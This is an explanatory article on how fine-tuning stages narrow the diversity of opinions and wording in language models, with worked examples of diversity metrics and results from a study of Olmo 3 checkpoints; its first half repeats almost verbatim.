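# Persona consistency and the range of views in fine-tuned language models

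## What consistency, nuance and diversity mean, and how they are measured

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one from those probabilities. Developers build a model in two phases. They first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or another character, that answers questions in a consistent manner. Post-trained models are steadier and more predictable than base models. Since about 2022, users and researchers have reported that they are also more uniform, first in their jokes and poems and later in their opinions on contested questions, but there is disagreement about how much of this uniformity post-training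 creates.

Suppose we ask a base model and its tuned version 100 times each whether voting should be compulsory, always in a fresh conversation. The answers vary because each token is drawn at random. In this invented example, 41 of the base model's replies favour compulsory voting, 33 oppose it, 8 favour it under some condition, and 18 drift into unrelated text. Of the tuned model's replies, 3 favour it, 2 oppose it, and 95 set out both sides and decline to choose. The range of views has narrowed, meaning that positions that used to be common have become rare among coherent answers to the same question, sampled in the same way. Losing the 18 unrelated replies does not count as narrowing, and neither would a mere change in which side has the majority. Anyone who saw only one reply from each model would probably still prefer the tuned model's.

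The hundred replies don't show whether the tuned model can still argue well for compulsory voting when a prompt asks it to. Default collapse occurs when a model mostly expresses one perspective even though the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. In-context steerability is the ability to express a specified perspective faithfully on request, which a model can retain despite default collapse.

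### The training stages

Next-token training adjusts the model to give high probability to the token that came next in its training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If writers continued a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the ideal base model does the same, which is why its answers vary.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. For example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. The model still learns to match frequencies, but now those of the demonstrations, so it takes on whatever manner the demonstrators share.

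A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives one number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one; Kirk and colleagues had about 64,000 such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y the reward becomes

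R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where RM is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier π makes them than π_SFT does. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. A small λ leaves the reward in charge; Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.05. The penalty ties the model to its SFT version and has no direct connection to the base model, so it cannot protect variety that SFT has already removed.

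Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the same kind of preference pairs, but without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, and λ plays the same role. RLHF and DPO are together called preference optimisation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program that compares a mathematical result with the known answer or runs tests on code. Some developers drop the KL penalty in this kind of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose main versions go through SFT, then DPO, then verifiable-reward training with no KL penalty. No program can check whether voting ought to be compulsory, so this last stage can affect opinions only as a side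 effect.

### Wording, meaning, stance and nuance

Lexical diversity, or variety of wording, is the easiest kind to count but the least informative about opinions, because two replies can make the same claim in almost entirely different words. Semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, is more informative but can also mislead. If one reply objects to compulsory voting because it restricts liberty and another because collecting fines is expensive, they differ in meaning but reach the same conclusion. Stance diversity is variety in the conclusions themselves. Two replies can take opposite stances and differ only by the word "not", which barely affects a count of words.

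Nuance is a property of a single answer and covers qualification, attention to context, and fair treatment of several views. Suppose the evidence makes a factual claim 80% likely. One model answers "yes" in 80 of 100 conversations and "no" in the other 20, while a second model answers "probably" every time. The second model has no stance diversity, but most people would rather consult it. On a question of value the preference is less obvious, because a hundred identical surveys of the arguments don't represent people who are firmly convinced of one view. A model can therefore have high nuance and low stance diversity, as the tuned model does in its 95 balanced replies, so measuring one does not measure the other.

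A persona is the character a model speaks as, either the default assistant or one that a prompt describes. It is consistent when its statements agree with each other and with its description, both over the turns of a conversation and across repeated samples. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes a tradeoff between this consistency and the range of perspectives a model can express. Early models, trained on discordant sources, produced incoherent personalities, which was a problem in conversation but useful for anyone who wanted to sample literature from many perspectives. Alignment research then made it possible to impose consistent personas.

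### Variation within one persona and between personas

Put like that, consistency and variety look like opposites. They need not be, because variety has two places to live.

Two hypothetical populations each contain a hundred personas, and every persona is asked many times about compulsory voting, with "yes" scored 1 and "no" scored 0. In the settled population, fifty personas always answer yes and fifty always answer no. In the wavering population, every persona answers as if by tossing a coin. The pooled answers split evenly in both populations, with a variance of 0.25. This total is the average variance within a persona plus the variance of the personas' averages. All of it lies between personas in the settled population and within them in the wavering one.

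Training for persona consistency ought to turn the wavering population into the settled one. The danger is that it produces a hundred personas who all answer no, every time. Each would be perfectly consistent with itself. Half of them, if their descriptions called for a yes, would have lost persona fidelity, the match between a persona's answers and its assigned traits, and the population would show persona collapse, the convergence of differently described personas on similar behaviour. A test that questions one persona repeatedly cannot detect this. (Studies of whole populations also ask how much of the space of opinion the personas cover, and in how many independent dimensions they differ.)

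Research that doesn't involve personas makes a related distinction between per-input and across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues compute per-input diversity by measuring how varied several answers to one prompt are, then averaging over prompts. For across-input diversity, they take one answer to each of many prompts and measure how varied those answers are. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that a model can give varied replies to each prompt and still show little variety across a whole test set, because the same few replies may recur from prompt to prompt.

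### The common measures

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Distinct-n pools all the answers in a set and divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the total number of n-grams, C. A score of 1 means that no n-gram is repeated. The ratio tends to fall as the text gets longer, a weakness that was known before computing. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) recounts that psychologists who used the ratio on children's speech found that a child's score fell the more the child talked. Every word added to the total, but only new words added to the number of different ones.

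Their remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides N by the number of different n-grams one would expect if every token came from an even draw over a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

Liu and colleagues compared the plain ratio and EAD with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, two systems tied at 2.35 on the plain ratio (as rescaled in the paper's table). The wordier of the two scored higher on EAD, 5.23 to 4.80, and crowdworkers also rated it higher, 5.35 to 5.08. Across all ten systems on that dataset, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for the plain ratio and 0.62 for EAD. The difference was smaller on the other dataset, where the correlations were 0.62 and 0.65.

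Self-BLEU, another lexical measure, shows how much each answer's n-grams overlap with those of the other answers, so a lower value means more variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports it alongside distinct-n and EAD for ten answers per prompt.

To measure how much answers vary in meaning, researchers pass each one through an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way. Mean pairwise embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

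The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, uses the same similarities differently. Ecologists express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares: four equally common species give 4, and four species of which one makes up nearly the whole population give little more than 1. To extend this to items without species labels, Friedman and Dieng arrange the similarities among n samples in an n-by-n matrix K, take the eigenvalues μ₁ … μₙ of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1, and treat them as shares:

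Vendi = exp(−Σ μᵢ log μᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all samples are identical, to n, the number of samples, when no two have anything in common. It reflects the number of distinct groups more clearly than the average distance does. In a large sample split into two, four or eight equal and wholly dissimilar groups, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. But the score reflects only the differences that the chosen similarity function detects. When both measures are computed from the same similarities, as Karouzos and colleagues note of their own study, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

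Contradiction scores come closest to measuring stance. A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, scored each contradiction +1, each neutral pair 0 and each entailment −1. Karouzos and colleagues rescale the classifier's probabilities so that 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality, and higher values mean the answers contradict one another on balance. Because these classifiers are trained on single sentences, researchers comparing longer answers have to sample sentences or match them by position, and may end up comparing the polite openings of two replies.

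Researchers disagree about how well these measures track human judgement. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant for the claim that such metrics align well with people's ratings of diversity, while Karouzos and colleagues cite the same evaluation for the claim that automatic metrics lag behind those ratings.

### Four answers with one stance

Here are two invented sets of answers to the voting question.

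| One stance, four wordings | Four stances, similar wording |
|---|---|
| No, the state must not force anyone to vote. | Yes, voting should be compulsory. |
| Turning out on polling day ought to remain a choice. | No, voting should not be compulsory. |
| Fines for staying home punish people who have done nothing wrong. | Voting should be compulsory in national elections only. |
| I would keep ballots voluntary, because abstaining is itself a political statement. | Whether voting should be compulsory depends on the country. |

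The one-stance set contains 42 words, 40 of them distinct, and the four-stance set contains 28, 16 of them distinct. The lexical scores below follow from those counts, counting each word as one token and assuming a vocabulary of 50,000. The embedding scores are based on an assumed cosine of 0.55 between any two answers in the one-stance set and 0.85 in the four-stance set, since encoders respond strongly to topic and phrasing. The NLI scores are based on the assumption that a classifier finds two entailments and four neutral pairs in the one-stance set, and three contradictions and three neutral pairs in the four-stance set.

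| Measure | One stance | Four stances |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| EAD, single words | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Vendi score (1 to 4) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| NLI score (above 1 = net contradiction) | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Effective number of stances, labelled by hand | 1 | 4 |

Every measure based on wording or embeddings ranks the sets in the wrong order for diversity of views. The contradiction score ranks them correctly but doesn't reliably identify agreement, because four remarks on unrelated subjects would score about 1, not far from the 0.67 for four people who fully agree. Answers can also contradict each other on facts that don't affect their conclusions. Only the measure in the last row captures the range of views, and it requires someone to read each answer and record its position. Applied to the opening example without the stray replies, the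 same calculation gives an effective number of positions of about 2.6 for the base model and 1.3 for the tuned one.

I built the example to break the measures, and real sets are less extreme.

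## What consistency, nuance and diversity mean, and how they are measured

A large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities. Developers build one in two phases. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, and it continues any text in whatever voice that text suggests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or some other character, that answers questions in a steadier and more predictable way. Since about 2022, users and researchers have reported that post-trained models are also more uniform, at first in their jokes and poems and later in the opinions they express on contested questions. They disagree about how much of that uniformity post-training creates.

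Suppose a researcher asks a base model and its tuned version a contested question, whether voting should be compulsory, a hundred times each, always in a fresh conversation. The answers vary because each token is drawn at random. In this invented example, 41 of the base model's replies favour compulsory voting, 33 oppose it, 8 favour it under some condition, and 18 drift into unrelated text. Of the tuned model's replies, 3 favour it, 2 oppose it, and 95 set out both sides and decline to choose. Someone who saw only one reply from each model would probably prefer the tuned model's. But the tuned model's range of views is narrower, because positions that were common among the base model's coherent answers have become rare when the same question is asked and the answers are sampled in the same way. Losing the 18 unrelated replies does not count as narrowing, nor would a change only in which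 side has the majority.

The hundred replies don't show whether the tuned model can still argue well for compulsory voting when prompted to. Default collapse means that a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. A model with default collapse can still have in-context steerability, which is the ability to express a specified perspective faithfully on request.

### The training stages

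Next-token training adjusts the model to give high probability to the token that came next in its training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If writers continued a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the ideal base model does the same, which is why it produces varied answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. For example, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. The model still learns to match frequencies, now those of the demonstrations, so it takes on whatever manner the demonstrators share.

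A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives one number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one; Kirk and colleagues had about 64,000 such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y the reward becomes

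R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where RM is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier π makes them than π_SFT does. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. A small λ leaves the reward in charge; Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.05. The penalty ties the model to its SFT version and has no direct connection to the base model, so it cannot protect variety that SFT has already removed.

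Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on the same kind of preference pairs, but without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The parameter λ plays the same role as in RLHF. RLHF and DPO are together called preference optimisation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program that checks a mathematical result against the known answer or runs tests on a piece of code. Some developers drop the KL penalty at this stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose main versions go through SFT, DPO and then verifiable-reward training without the penalty. No program can check whether voting should be compulsory, so verifiable rewards can affect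 opinions only as a side effect.

### Wording, meaning, stance and nuance

Lexical diversity, or variety of wording, is the easiest kind to count but the least informative about opinions, because two replies can make the same claim with hardly a word in common. Semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, is more informative about opinions but can also mislead. For example, if one reply opposes compulsory voting on grounds of liberty and another opposes it because of the cost of collecting fines, they differ in meaning but reach the same conclusion. Stance diversity is variety in the conclusions themselves. A single "not" can reverse a reply's conclusion while barely changing a count of its words.

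Nuance is a property of an individual answer, and covers qualification, attention to context, and fair treatment of several views. If the evidence makes a factual claim 80% likely, one model might answer "yes" in 80 of 100 conversations and "no" in the other 20, while another answers "probably" every time. The second model has no stance diversity, but most people would rather consult it. The preference is less obvious on questions of value, because a hundred identical surveys of the arguments leave out people who are simply convinced of one view. High nuance and low stance diversity can occur together, as they do in the tuned model's 95 balanced replies, so a study that measures one has not measured the other.

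A persona is the character a model speaks as, either the default assistant or one that a prompt describes. It is consistent when its statements agree with each other and with its description, both over the turns of a conversation and across repeated samples. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes a tradeoff between consistency and range. Early models, trained on discordant sources, produced incoherent personalities, which was a fault in conversation but helped anyone who wanted to sample literature from many perspectives. Alignment research then made it possible to impose consistent personas.

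### Variation within one persona and between personas

Consistency and variety need not be opposites, although that account makes them look that way, because a single persona's answers can vary and typical answers can also differ from one persona to another.

Two hypothetical populations each contain a hundred personas. Every persona answers a question about compulsory voting many times, with "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0. In the first population, fifty personas always answer yes and fifty always answer no. In the second, every persona answers at random, with yes and no equally likely. The pooled answers split evenly in both populations, with a variance of 0.25. This variance is the sum of the average variance within a persona and the variance of the personas' own averages. It lies entirely between personas in the first population and entirely within them in the second.

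Training for persona consistency ought to turn the wavering population into the settled one. The danger is that it produces a hundred personas who all answer no, every time. Each would be perfectly consistent with itself. Those whose descriptions called for a yes would have lost persona fidelity, the match between a persona's answers and its assigned traits, and the population would show persona collapse, the convergence of differently described personas on similar behaviour. A test that questions one persona repeatedly cannot detect this. (Studies of whole populations also ask how much of the space of opinion the personas cover, and in how many independent dimensions they differ.)

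Kirk and colleagues draw a related distinction in work that does not involve personas. They measure per-input diversity as the spread among several answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts, and across-input diversity as the spread among single answers to many prompts. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that a model can give varied replies to each prompt and still produce a narrow range of replies over a whole test set.

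### The common measures

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Distinct-n pools all the answers in a set and divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the total number of n-grams, C. A score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats. Psychologists noticed the weakness of this ratio long before language models existed. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) recounts that a child's score fell the more the child talked, because every word adds to the total but only new words add to the count of different ones.

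Their remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides N by the number of different n-grams one would expect if every token came from an even draw over a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

Liu and colleagues compared both scores with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, two systems tied on the plain ratio, but the wordier one scored higher on EAD (5.23 to 4.80 in the study's scaled units) and in the crowdworkers' ratings (5.35 to 5.08). Across all ten systems, using EAD instead of the plain ratio raised the rank correlation with human judgement from 0.42 to 0.62 on that dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

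Self-BLEU, another lexical measure, scores how much each answer's n-grams overlap with those of the other answers, so a lower value means more variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports it alongside distinct-n and EAD for ten answers per prompt.

To measure how much answers vary in meaning, researchers pass each one through an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Mean pairwise embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

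The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, puts such similarities to a different use. Ecologists express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares: four equally common species give 4, and four species of which one makes up nearly the whole population give little more than 1. To extend this to items without species labels, Friedman and Dieng arrange the similarities among n samples in an n-by-n matrix K, take the eigenvalues μ₁ … μₙ of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1, and treat them as shares:

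Vendi = exp(−Σ μᵢ log μᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. It remains sensitive to added variety where the average distance levels off. For a large sample divided into two, four or eight equal and wholly dissimilar groups, the average distance rises from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. However, the score reflects only the differences captured by the chosen similarity function. When the Vendi score and the average distance are calculated from the same similarities, as Karouzos and colleagues note of their own study, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

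Contradiction scores come closest to measuring stance. A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier takes two sentences and classifies them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, scored each contradiction +1, each neutral pair 0 and each entailment −1. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities, rescaled so that 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality, and anything higher means the answers contradict one another on balance. These classifiers are trained on single sentences, so for longer answers researchers have to sample sentences or match them by position, and may end up comparing one reply's opening courtesy with another's main argument.

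Researchers disagree about how well the measures match human judgement. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant to support their claim that the metrics they use align well with people's ratings of diversity, while Karouzos and colleagues cite it to support the claim that automatic metrics measure diversity less well than people do.

### Four answers with one stance

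Consider two invented sets of answers to the voting question.

| One stance, four wordings | Four stances, similar wording |
|---|---|
| No, the state must not force anyone to vote. | Yes, voting should be compulsory. |
| Turning out on polling day ought to remain a choice. | No, voting should not be compulsory. |
| Fines for staying home punish people who have done nothing wrong. | Voting should be compulsory in national elections only. |
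| I would keep ballots voluntary, because abstaining is itself a political statement. | Whether voting should be compulsory depends on the country. |

The one-stance set contains 42 words, 40 of them distinct, and the four-stance set contains 28, 16 of them distinct. The lexical scores below are calculated from these counts, with each word treated as one token and a vocabulary of 50,000. The embedding row uses an assumed cosine of 0.55 between any two answers in the one-stance set and 0.85 in the four-stance set, because encoders respond strongly to topic and phrasing. The NLI row uses assumed classifier results of two entailments and four neutral pairs in the one-stance set, and three contradictions and three neutral pairs in the four-stance set.

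| Measure | One stance | Four stances |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| EAD, single words | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Vendi score (1 to 4) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| NLI score (above 1 = net contradiction) | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Effective number of stances, labelled by hand | 1 | 4 |

The measures based on wording or embeddings all rank the sets in the wrong order for diversity of views. The contradiction score ranks them correctly but understates how similar the agreeing replies are. Four replies in full agreement score 0.67, not far below the score of about 1 that four remarks on unrelated subjects would get. Replies can also contradict each other on facts that do not affect their conclusions. Only the hand-labelled row gives the diversity of views, and it requires someone to read each answer and record its position. The same calculation on the hundred replies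 from each model, excluding the stray ones, gives an effective number of positions of about 2.6 for the base model and 1.3 for the tuned one.

Measures of wording and of meaning can move in opposite directions in real data too. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a tuned version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that tuned models use varied phrasing to express the same content. Some of the rise in EAD may instead come from less repetition within each story. EAD pools all n-grams, so a base model that repeats itself within a story scores low even if its stories differ from each other.

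### How a model can look more diverse than it is

Temperature (T) is a setting that the user chooses when sampling. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model begins its reply with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time at T = 1, the same model's split is 75 to 25 at T = 2 and about 97.5 to 2.5 at T = 0.6. Kirk and colleagues sampled at T = 1. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model was 1.0, and also cut off the least likely tokens. Their scores can therefore be compared within each study but not between the two.

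Shorter answers tend to score higher on distinct-n, and EAD corrects for this only slightly when the set is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000, EAD lowers the denominator by only about 5% for sixteen answers of 300 tokens, compared with about 31% for 2,000 sentences of 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues, who used sets of 2,000 sentences, found that EAD held steady across lengths for film subtitles but fell as texts got longer for Twitter. Length may also have distorted a comparison by Kirk and colleagues. Their first tests on instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences in diversity, which they attributed to metrics designed for short outputs and to RLHF models' tendency to write longer answers.

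Incoherent text is the most troublesome of these confounds because base models produce more of it. Incoherent outputs usually differ from one another, so they score well on nearly every measure of diversity. For this reason, Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. When answers can be marked right or wrong, researchers can also compute diversity over all answers and then over only the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this and found that the share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers ranged from under 10% on a coding test to 83% on an instruction-following test. The rest of the loss came from the disappearance of incorrect answers.

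Whether voting should be compulsory has no correct answer, so a study of opinions must screen responses for coherence instead, and contradiction scores do not help with this. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values, one tuned Olmo model's contradiction score, based on natural language inference (NLI), stayed above 1 while its embedding distance fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the model was expressing a real range of views or contradicting itself. They add that their metrics show that perspectives have narrowed, but not which ones have been lost.

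### Early reports

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generators that learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. Conjecture's 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* applied it to text-davinci-002, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. At temperature 1, the model repeatedly gave almost the same reply when asked whether bugs are real. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, whereas the base model spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the answers became varied.

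The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Its author issued a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in an RLHF model. It also reported that RLHF outputs sometimes had higher entropy than the base model's. A commenter on the follow-up was not persuaded, citing reinforcement learning's long history of collapsing onto few behaviours, the change in GPT-4's calibration after RLHF, and ChatGPT's tendency to rhyme when told not to. Both sides relied on a few commercial models whose training they could not inspect.

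In a later controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished outputs. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

In a conference paper the same year, Kirk and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse than the SFT model's in EAD and embedding distance. Across posts, the gap was smaller but still present. Picking the best of 16 SFT samples with the same reward model left across-input diversity on those two measures as high as before or higher, so the reward model alone did not cause the gap across posts. Raising λ, which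 should have kept the model closer to its SFT version, reduced diversity further. The NLI score showed no meaningful difference between the models, but this has little bearing on opinions because summaries of one post contain few opinions that could conflict. The comparison also started from the SFT model, so it did not measure how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

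## How much diversity is lost at each stage of tuning

To measure how much variety SFT removes, researchers need the base model and every checkpoint that followed it, but many developers publish only the last one. Early researchers used the models available to them and attributed the loss to different stages. O'Mahony and colleagues, who mostly used small models from the open Pythia family, traced the loss in creative writing to the reward-based step. In 2025 Xingyu Dang and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT, and Max Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in storytelling at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues, who review these findings, point out that none of the studies separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint for every stage, along with the training data, which makes a closer comparison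 possible.

### Three routes from one base model

All 13 checkpoints in the comparison have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model. The Think models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their SFT set holds about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, they go through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT set of about 2.2 million examples leaves out the reasoning traces, adds examples of calling software functions, and uses answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They then go through the same two later stages. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

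Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks cover summarisation, mathematics, code, instruction following, stories and contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only the answers a user would read. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's score.

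| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The distance falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so sixteen answers are equivalent to fewer than two distinct ones.

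In the RL-Zero row, reinforcement learning appears to remove little diversity, but these models also changed much less than Think and Instruct in other respects. They solve 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero rewards did not concern storytelling, so the models' stories stayed about as varied and as good as the base model's. The loss of diversity also depended somewhat on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

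### Where the loss falls on open-ended tasks

Six of the 15 tasks are mathematics or code, where users may want a narrower set of answers, so the averages are a poor measure of diversity of opinion. The next table separately shows four tasks that are more relevant to opinions, plus one summarisation task for contrast.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: kept | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: kept |
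|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (contested values) | −75 | −3 | 22% | −65 | −11 | 22% |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | −52 | −2 | 52% | −61 | −2 | 35% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | 37% | −49 | −9 | 37% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −66 | −13 | 21% | −8 | −48 | 33% |
| XSum (news summaries) | −80 | −6 | 20% | −37 | −44 | 18% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses at SFT when the data is narrow and drops most sharply at DPO when the data is broader. Instruct fits this pattern on six of the 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA and XSum. On PRISM, WildBench and WritingPrompts, SFT accounts for most of the loss in both lineages. Someone worried about the range of views should therefore look first at the SFT demonstrations, even for a model like Instruct, whose average loss at DPO is large.

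TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Karouzos and colleagues discuss it alongside the value-laden tasks, although its questions have correct answers. Think lost 79% of its diversity on these questions. Tuning removed some correct minority answers and left the misconceptions in place. Think's first answer was right 8.6% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the base model, and the share of questions for which at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. The most common of the 16 answers was right less often than the first.

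Sampling temperature complicates all of these comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, and its average embedding distance rose from 0.32 to 0.37. The lower temperature made the base model look less diverse than it normally is, which if anything understates the loss. But they checked only the base model, and the tuned models would presumably have varied more at 1.0 as well.

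### Why two teachers might produce a narrow student

Karouzos and colleagues propose that SFT reduces diversity because it trains the student with cross-entropy, a next-token loss. Since probabilities add up to 1, any probability the student assigns to answers its teachers never give leaves less for the answers they do give, which raises the cross-entropy.

Suppose a base model splits its replies about compulsory voting among five arguments, while two teacher models, both already tuned as assistants, give a balanced survey nine times out of ten. A student that learns perfectly from the teachers will also give the survey nine times out of ten, leaving at most a tenth of its replies for the five arguments. The teachers' replies are a low-entropy target, meaning that a few answers have nearly all the probability. The training has worked as intended, but the student loses the base model's variety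 because the teachers' replies did not contain it.

The same reasoning would explain why DPO reduced Think's diversity so little. DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected answer. Once a model's answers are all much alike, both answers in a pair are close to what it already writes, so there is little diversity left to remove. Instruct was more diverse before DPO and lost more of that diversity during it.

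The Instruct lineage lost 38% of its diversity at SFT, while Think lost 62%. This suggests that broader sources help, but the comparison is not clean because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The 38% is therefore the net result of a first round of SFT that narrowed the model and a second that partly widened it again. Karouzos and colleagues put the median recovery at 40% of the lost diversity, and they acknowledge that a collapsed model may respond to training differently from a fresh one.

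The recovery is also uneven. By the published scores, the second round recovered 89% of the lost diversity on TruthfulQA and 85% on algebra problems, but only 13% on PRISM and 12% on WritingPrompts. On WildBench, it left the model less varied than before. If broader sources caused the recovery, they helped least on the tasks where a range of views is most important.

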